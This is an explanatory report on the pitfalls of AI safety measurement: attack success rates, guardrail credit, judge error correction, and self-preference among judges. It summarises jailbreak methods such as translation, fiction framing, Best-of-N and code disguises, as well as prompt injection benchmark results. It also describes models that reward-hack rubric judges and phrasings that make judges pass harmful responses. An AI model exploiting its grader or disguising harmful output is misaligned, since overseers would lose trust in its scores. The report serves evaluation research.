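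A model that refused only that request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category without a single clear violation. If an update made it refuse the seven borderline requests as well, the rate would fall to 20%. The developer could announce a 78% reduction, though the update might have only made the model less helpful, which testing on benign requests could reveal.

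Better requests don't remove the problem, because test sets still sample different things. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five benchmarks on 13 open models. All five draw their categories from AI companies' policies. They scored every set of requests with every benchmark's scoring method, so they could change the requests while holding the scoring fixed. Changing the requests alone typically moved a model's rate of unsafe responses by about ten percentage points (a median standard deviation of 0.099). The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning. The scoring methods agreed most on requests chosen for having specific answers and least on a set filtered for highly toxic wording, since a request can sound vile without making clear what a harmful answer would contain.

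OpenAI's warning about comparing scores across system cards applies to Anthropic's cards too. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 on a prompt injection benchmark. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists Opus 5 at 4.8% on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, beside 1.0% for Fable 5.1. By then, the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the test setup had changed. Fable 5.1's rate is 50% lower than the July figure for Opus 5 and 79% lower than the new one.

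Requests sampled from real traffic are the right denominator for a claim about everyday use, and the only sound basis for claiming that a model handles one kind of harm better than another. In a hand-written set, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, the requests about adult content may be much easier to handle than those about hate. Deliberately difficult requests are more useful for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of a model, since ordinary traffic may contain too few failures to show a difference.

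### Responses left out

Some responses are neither harmful nor properly safe. The model may return nothing or produce gibberish, or the software may crash. Suppose that of the fictional new version's 500 responses, 12 are harmful, 388 are harmless and 100 are blank:

| Treatment of the blanks | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not harmful | 12 / 500 | 2.4% |
| Leave them out | 12 / 400 | 3.0% |
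| Count them as failures | 112 / 500 | 22.4% |

The first rate is right for measuring what an attacker obtains, because an empty response doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The last is right for a service that has to respond well to people in distress, where giving no response is also a failure. Excluding cases makes sense if the test itself went wrong for reasons unrelated to the request or the model, such as a network outage, but rerunning them is better.

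Exclusions mislead most when they affect one side of a comparison more than the other. Suppose the old version answered all 500 requests and gave 60 harmful responses, 40 of them to the 100 requests that the new version left blank. On the 400 requests that both versions answered, harmful responses fell from 20 to 12, a reduction of 40%. The headline reduction of 80%, from 60 to 12, is correct for the total number of harmful responses, but 40 of the 48 that disappeared did so because the new version failed to answer. Only the other eight are a sign of better answers. The team should report the number of blanks for each version and the result on the requests that both answered.

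Published studies handle such cases differently. Huang and colleagues filtered out responses that contained only technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker, because their judge was labelling them as successful attacks. They had 392 responses per request, so losing a few left the number of requests unchanged, but in a study with one response per request, the whole request would drop out of the denominator. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) automatically classify empty responses as refusals, to allow for filtering by the companies that host some of the models.

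Misunderstood requests are harder to classify. When Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses to requests translated into less common languages, they found that in 31 the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Counting these responses as safe is reasonable if the question is whether this model gave harmful help. But it provides little evidence of how well the model's refusals would hold up, because a model with better Zulu might understand the request and comply. Bowen and colleagues' argument about models that lack dangerous knowledge also applies to models that lack the language.

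Researchers can also leave out whole categories and models. Anthropic's prompt injection comparison omits the computer-use scenarios for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Fable 5.1 was weakest in those scenarios, with a 4.1% attack success rate in 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. An overall rate for Qwen therefore covers a different mix of tasks from Fable's, which Anthropic discloses under the chart. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions that produced the attacks, because attackers had tailored their attempts to those models and the results would make them look worse than the rest. That exclusion makes the comparison fairer, and readers can judge it because Anthropic gives the rule.

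### Refusals the model would have made anyway

Many products screen requests with a guardrail, a filter that blocks those it classifies as unsafe before they reach the model. The model can also refuse requests that the guardrail lets through. A developer who credits the guardrail with all of the system's refusals is including some that the model made.

Zhang and colleagues separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's own. Their guardrails replace the model's response with a fixed sentence whenever they block a request, so they counted exact matches to that sentence as guardrail refusals. A language model judge then identified the model's own refusals among the requests that got through. They tested one text guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per combination. The attacker disguised the text requests either as program code to complete or in formal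 logic.

| What the guardrail read | Its refusals per 100 requests | The model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The guardrail in the first row reads only text, so it never received the request. It blocked no harmless images either, so the 0% reflects missing input rather than a failure to recognise harmful content. The second row shows what a company would get if attackers used these disguises on its product. The 99% cannot occur in real use, because a guardrail that could read the original request would already have defeated the disguise. It arises when the test software gives the guardrail the benchmark's plain text. Zhang and colleagues examined other researchers'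 published test code and found that its structure makes this mistake easy, but the only inflated results they identify are from their own experiments.

System-wide totals can hide these differences. When the requests were in images, one of the open models and a guardrail that reads images together refused 100 out of 100, with the guardrail producing 99 of the refusals. The same model with a text-only guardrail refused 91 out of 100, and the guardrail produced none of those refusals. The gap was much larger with Pixtral 12B, a model that often complies with such requests. Attack success was 60% with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

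The guardrail's share of refusals is still not the share of harm it prevents, as Zhang and colleagues stress. A guardrail acts first, so it gets credit for blocking requests that the model would have refused a moment later. To find out what it adds, a tester has to run the same requests without it. For one model and the code disguise, attack success was 57% without WildGuard and 48% with it. This one guardrail therefore:

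- blocked 28% of all requests
- produced 45% of the system's refusals
- prevented about 16% of the successful attacks (9 of 57)

An operator can use the first figure to see how much traffic the guardrail will stop under this kind of attack, and the second to see which component is refusing. A buyer deciding whether to install the guardrail needs the third, along with the nine-point absolute reduction. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the guardrail lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when the test gave it the original request. The experiment tested only two small models and two disguises, so the exact values won't carry over to other products.

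It can also be unclear which model deserves credit when a product switches between models. During the prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to the older Opus 4.8, which could have made Fable 5.1 look safer than it was. To check, Anthropic split the results by model. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled (0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%).

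## How errors by the judge change the result

The counts so far have assumed that the judge labels every response correctly. No judge does, and different kinds of judge make different mistakes.

The simplest kind of judge is keyword matching. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none, whether or not the response contains anything harmful. Another kind is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. A general language model can also act as the judge if it is given written instructions. With StrongREJECT, a widely used set of instructions, the model labels the response as a refusal or not and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Refusals score 0. Other responses score (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,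 which runs from 0 to 1, and researchers choose a threshold for counting the attack as successful, such as 0.5.

The fourth kind of judge is a person. Researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they check the other three, although people disagree too. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two criteria behind that verdict. The labelling rules also affect the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used human labels of "failed", "partially successful" and "successful", and counted partial successes as successes. A stricter rule would have given a lower true success rate.

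A false positive is a harmless response that the judge labels harmful. A false negative is a harmful response that it labels harmless. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran a classifier and three small language models on 596 responses that people had already labelled. About 270 of them (45%) were harmful. The counts below follow from Gao's published accuracy figures:

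| Judge | Harmful responses labelled harmful | Harmless responses labelled harmful | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 (97%) | 52 of 326 (16%) | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 (65%) | 41 of 326 (13%) | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 (17%) | 3 of 326 (1%) | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 (6%) | 2 of 326 (1%) | 3% |

One judge labeled 53% of the responses harmful, while another labeled 3% of the same responses harmful. Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models, which may explain some of their misses. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set to validate it.

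### From the true rate to the measured rate

The classifier in the first row flagged 97% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones. Together these make 315 of 596, or 53%. The same sum works for any judge:

measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the fictional team's true rates are 12% before the training and 2.4% after it, and its judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%:

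- old version: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 88% = 19.6%
- new version: 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 97.6% = 11.9%

False positives make the 80% reduction look like 39%, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. A judge that missed half the harmful responses but never flagged a harmless one would measure true rates of 12% and 2.4% as 6% and 1.2%, which is still an 80% reduction.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true failure rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which is 50% for the judge above. Well-defended models usually fail far less often than that, so tests tend to overstate their failure rates.

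As long as the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, its errors can hide an improvement but won't create one, apart from chance. Different error rates can. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it measures attack success rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply these counts per 100 responses:

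| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses labelled harmful | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses labelled harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

If B were the old version of a model and A the new one, the developer could announce a 23% reduction when nothing had improved. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy combines the two kinds of error into one number.

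Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%, where lower is safer) but less safe under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

### Correcting for the errors

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

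true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the fictional team's old version, this gives (19.6% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 12%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. It works only if the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones and the error rates used are right for each version.

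An intervention that changes only a model's style can change the judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels of the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's true positive rate fell from 88% to 64%, and its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%.

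Now suppose that a developer's update makes a model write in this style and does nothing else. The true rate of harmful responses stays at 30%, but the measured rate drops:

- before: 0.88 × 30% + 0.22 × 70% = 41.8%
- after: 0.64 × 30% + 0.14 × 70% = 29.0%

The developer could report 31% fewer harmful responses. Correcting each rate with the error rates for that version removes the illusion:

- before: (41.8% − 22%) / (88% − 22%) = 30%
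- after: (29.0% − 14%) / (64% − 14%) = 30%

If the developer had checked the judge only on the old version and used those error rates for both versions, the corrected rate for the new version would have been (29.0% − 22%) / (88% − 22%) = 10.6%. The reported reduction would have been 65%, so the correction would have doubled the false improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one set of error rates between models.

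With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the same update would appear to increase the rate of harmful responses from 37% to 42%. This is because the judge's false positive rate rose from 12% to 18% on the stories, and its true positive rate rose from 96% to 98%. All these error rates are rough because they come from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of judge on a larger set of attacks. They tried eight jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests against three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). The judges were keyword matching, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. These are some of the average success rates across the three models:

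| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Setting the request in a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Rephrasing it persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the most effective of the eight attacks when scored by keyword matching or the classifier, and the least effective when scored by the language model. A filter that blocked every translation attack and nothing else would reduce the average success rate by 18% under keyword matching, 39% under the classifier and 1% under the language model.

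Keyword matching is clearly wrong about many of the translation attacks, because it counts responses as successes even when they only translate the request back into English. The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier passes far more translation attacks than the language model but no science-fiction ones, so it isn't just stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for individual responses, so they could not calculate either judge's error rates. Two of the attacks also used the same Qwen3 model to write prompts or judge progress. The 2.7% is therefore one judge's result and may differ from the true rate.

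The ranking reversal mentioned earlier occurred on Vicuna, with the language-model judge. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and the science-fiction attack succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, across five separate searches, while the science-fiction attack could generate only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five responses, the science-fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

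Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A judge accurate enough for single responses may therefore be far too inaccurate when one flagged response out of many counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unmodified request 100 times to Llama 2. The success rate was 100% when judged by keywords, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the language model and about 42% by an informal human review.

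### A coin flip on the hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automated judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in tests of attacks. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models to 100 requests, sent directly or with one of four jailbreak methods, and compared four judges with those labels. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

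Yet the same classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses. The attacks and models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose responses for labelling. They showed people only the responses that a separate judge, a classifier version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so that judge was wrong about 78% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.) For the main accuracy comparison, Schwinn and colleagues used 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful and half harmless.

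This selection saves labour, because most responses in such tests are plain refusals that nobody needs to check. It also removes the cases that judges find easiest. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses:

| | Number | Labelled correctly by a second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless but confusing | 100 | 50 |
| Plain refusals | 800 | 800 |

Suppose the second judge is right about 910 of 1,000 responses, or 91%. If a first judge flags the 200 harmful and confusing responses, and people label only those, the second judge's measured accuracy is 55%, or 110 of 200. The headline comparing judges to coin flips is a finding about hard cases and can't be read as the accuracy of judges on all responses.

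A judge's errors on hard cases can change how attacks rank. Best-of-N, a jailbreak method, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags just one response as harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people found harmful.

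Gao recommends the same correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, for classifiers that flag too much. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, because the result equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's true positive rate. For the weakest judge in Gao's study, the corrected rate is 2.7%, although people found 45% of the responses harmful. Schwinn and colleagues have no labels for unflagged responses, so they can't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

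Taking a majority vote of several judges may not solve the problem, because judges can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on labels that people rejected. When three judges were all wrong about a response, the accuracy of the fourth fell as low as 17%. Shared errors may be rarer across all responses, since this sample included only responses that one judge had already labeled harmful.

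### Apologies and style in later tests

The concern about style comes from tests of older judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges on pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The right answer was a tie. The most affected judge preferred the apologetic version by a net margin of up to 98%, although one judge preferred the version without the apology. In a more realistic test, with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate (the share of comparisons it won) by at most 15 percentage points.

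Newer judges vary widely. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed sentences to 600 responses without altering the responses themselves, and gave them to eight judges. The most effective addition was a refusal followed by an offer to speak hypothetically, placed before a harmful response. It changed these shares of correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe":

| Judge | Verdicts changed |
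|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% |

If a developer's update only added this opening to the 300 harmful responses, GPT-4o-mini would count 235 of them as unsafe instead of 291, an apparent improvement of 19%. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a different sentence, which presented the response as material for a university course and changed 12.3% of its verdicts. Sentences that affected only the tone, such as disclaimers, changed at most about 2% of verdicts on average for any of the language-model judges.

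When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered it only to 18.2%, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time. The study did not include the largest current models.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge, varying its instructions rather than the responses it judged. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered no more verdicts than rerunning the judge, which altered 6.3%. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59% of verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. A good judge should respond to a change of policy, but this means a developer who loosens the rubric between two tests could report a large improvement in an unchanged model. Other judges may follow the rubric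 less closely. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the judges it tested largely applied their own safety standards even when given a custom policy.

### Checking the judge on the study's own responses

A judge's accuracy on a public dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy in a new study. Researchers need human labels for a sample of responses from their own study, with enough from each version to estimate both error rates separately. The labellers should not know which version produced a response.

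Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, labelled 600 jailbreak attempts on four models and had two people independently label a fifth of them. Their automated judge, which combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), so misses alone would barely distort a comparison of those two models. Comparing topics is riskier, because the judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of all attacks succeeded in both areas, the judge would detect successes in about 34% of biology attempts and 44% of cybersecurity attempts.

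How the researchers choose the sample affects these error rates. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues balanced the sample between responses the judge had flagged and responses it hadn't. This finds more harmful responses for the same effort. But if the judge flags only a tenth of responses in the full test, a balanced sample includes too few unflagged responses, and so too few of the harmful responses the judge missed. Researchers have to weight the two groups by their shares of the full test before calculating the error rates.

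Correcting for the judge's errors can be useless if its error rates were measured on responses that were easier or harder to judge than the study's own. Checked against 859 human labels, the judge used by Maple and colleagues missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. In the benchmark itself, the measured rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. With the error rates from the labelled sample, the judge would have flagged more than that even if every response were safe, and the correction gives an impossible true rate of −59% for plain requests. The judge's error rates must have been much lower in the benchmark, perhaps because the labelled responses, which came from 15 requests and a different group of models, were harder to judge.

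The number of labels matters too. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 30% and a measured rate of 30%. Researchers would need about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval (a range of plausible true rates) narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited responses for the judge to label. That is much too wide for rates like the fictional team's 2.4%. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, the true positive rate cancels out and the corrected relative reduction is:

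(old measured rate − new measured rate) / (old measured rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the measured rates are 12% and 2.4%, and the judge has the same error rates on both versions. The true reduction is then 80% if there are no false positives, 87% if the false positive rate is 1%, and 96% if it is 2%. To tell the last two cases apart by checking 200 harmless responses, we would have to distinguish about two errors from about four. The range is wider if the false positive rate can differ between versions. With a true positive rate of 90% for both and a false positive rate between 0% and 2% for each, the reduction could be anywhere from 77% to 97%.

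The fictional team could avoid most of this by having people label all 1,000 responses. In a larger study, they could label every flagged response and a random sample of the others from each version. That would catch the false positives and give an estimate of how many harmful responses the judge missed. Human labelling wouldn't fix requests that are unlike those of real users, unequal numbers of attempts, or labelling rules that leave out the harm a reader cares about. If an update changes how the model writes, the team would also need to label a new sample, even if the requests, the rubric and the judge stay the same.

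## When the judge uses the same rubric as the training

An update that changes how a model writes can also change how often a judge scores it wrongly. This is especially likely when the same judge or rubric was used to train the model, because training favours any response that earns a high score, including responses that don't deserve one.

The circle has four steps:

1. A developer writes down how the model should behave, in a specification or a rubric.
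2. The developer trains the model with that text. People or another model may write example responses that follow it, or a judge may score the model's own attempts against it. The second method is a form of reinforcement learning: the score is the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.
3. The model gets better at producing responses that satisfy the text, as the training judge applies it.
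4. A judge scores the finished model against the same text.

In an invented example, a rubric for conversations with suicidal users gives one point each for expressing sympathy, giving a crisis line number and suggesting that the user contact a friend. The old model responds to what the user wrote and earns one point. The new model gives the same paragraph every time and earns all three. The score rises from 33% to 100% even if the judge makes no mistakes, but nobody has checked whether the new responses help users more.

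Training and testing can overlap in four ways:

| What they share | What this can inflate |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Progress on the listed criteria, while unlisted faults get worse |
| Judge model | Credit for responses that exploit this judge's mistakes |
| Model family | Scores for responses that resemble the judge's own, and credit for mistakes that related models also make |
| Prompts | Performance on familiar requests, which may not carry over to new ones |

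Using different models for the training labels and the judging can still leave an overlap. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes its test scores as decoupled from the training reward, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels behind the reward and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the results, but both models are from the same family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that researchers can also create an overlap by accident if they use the same underlying model or a similar prompt in two places.

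### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of the judge from the effect of the rubric. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. Each question had its own rubric. A judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was:

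reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores the minus signs on undesirable criteria, so a response earns points for avoiding a fault. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for advising a visit to the doctor and −2 for inventing a side effect. A response that states the dose, omits the advice and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. In the study's own rubrics every weight was positive, so a criterion about a fault had to be worded as the absence of that fault.

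For each subject, one run used a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference came from the judges. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning those it marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. They calculated what share of these, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected:

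| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score did not. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model improved at first and then mostly learned to exploit its judge. A developer who reported only the training judge's score would have counted that exploitation as progress too.

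The 65% covers only the credits gained in the latest 25 steps, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the whole improvement was false. Part of the rise may also come from slowing progress, because once a model stops meeting new criteria, mistakes make up a larger share of its new credits. But the figure probably understates the mistakes, because it leaves out every credit that even one panel member accepted.

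The most common mistake, which accounted for a third of the 53,447 cases, was giving full credit when a criterion required two things and the response contained only one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Starting with a larger model didn't help. In medicine, with the weak judge, the share of rejected credits also rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

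A test with other rubrics gave similar results. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, still above its starting score. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

### Checking the result with a second judge

Having another judge grade the results is an informative check only if nothing else changes. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash scoring its attempts against rubrics written by experts. On 81 prompts not used in training, the average score from the same judge rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

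The shared judge may not account for all of the missing 41% of the gain. Rao and Callison-Burch generated new responses for the second judge, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effect of the judge with chance differences between responses. They had also tested ten stages of the training on these same 81 prompts and reported the best. Luck probably raised that stage's score, so the gain would probably shrink with new responses under any judge.

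In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by regrading saved responses with a different judge. They proposed a method that trains with two judges at once. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the results on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same responses, the ranking of methods stayed similar and the new method still came first. Using GPT-4o-mini for both training and grading is therefore unlikely to explain why the new method won.

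A second judge is even more useful when researchers consult it throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent one. They graded the models on held-out rubrics, which shared no criteria with the training rubrics. In medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. This divergence could occur if a judge's mistakes changed as the model changed. A constant bias toward leniency or strictness couldn't produce it, because the two scores would still move in the same direction.

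Yang and colleagues propose removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on any single one. Tests still use the full rubric. These are the shares of criteria that their largest science models passed after 600 steps:

| Training | According to GPT-4o-mini | According to Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at every step | 89.5% | 46.0% |
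| About half removed at each step | 88.3% | 53.4% |

The training judge scored the model slightly worse after the change, while the independent judge scored it clearly better. With the method, Claude's score for the science model still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without it. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Judges that favour their relatives

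A judge can favour a model that it did not help to train. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a test. For each judge, the study divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

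On programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so such mistakes were rare. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did, but Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded other models.

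Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response does little to stop judges from favouring their own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. Judges also favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves. Style may be part of the reason, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that putting all the responses into one style reduced self-preference.

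For safety claims, a judge's possible favouritism towards its own model family matters most when a developer compares its model with a rival's. If a Claude model judges two versions of Claude, any favouritism applies to both and may largely cancel out. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, in which a Claude model judged Claude Opus 5, is therefore better evidence of how Opus 5 compares with an earlier Claude than of how it compares with a GPT model.

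The favouritism won't cancel out if the training made the new version more like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this by training copies of two small models on 30,000 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three larger models then judged contests between the copies. For each copy, Li and colleagues compared its win rate under the judge that had written its training data with the average of that rate and its win rate under the opponent's judge. If a copy wins 60% of contests according to its own judge and 40% according to the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 / 50 = 20%. They averaged this excess over the two copies in each pair:

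| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen-2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In two of the three pairs, the judges strongly favoured their own copies, while in the third they hardly did. Both of those pairs include Gemini, so a test with only three judges can't establish how common the problem is. The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes such relationships as typical of alignment work, because developers often use an earlier version of the same model as the judge.

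A developer could make this mistake without using a judge in training. It might train a model on thousands of example refusals written by GPT-4o, then use GPT-4o to judge whether the new model refuses better than the old one. Some of the measured improvement could come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to refusals that resemble its own.

### When a good judge applies an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the rubric itself. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare it with the original model on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

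| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 9% for avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. During training, the responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones.

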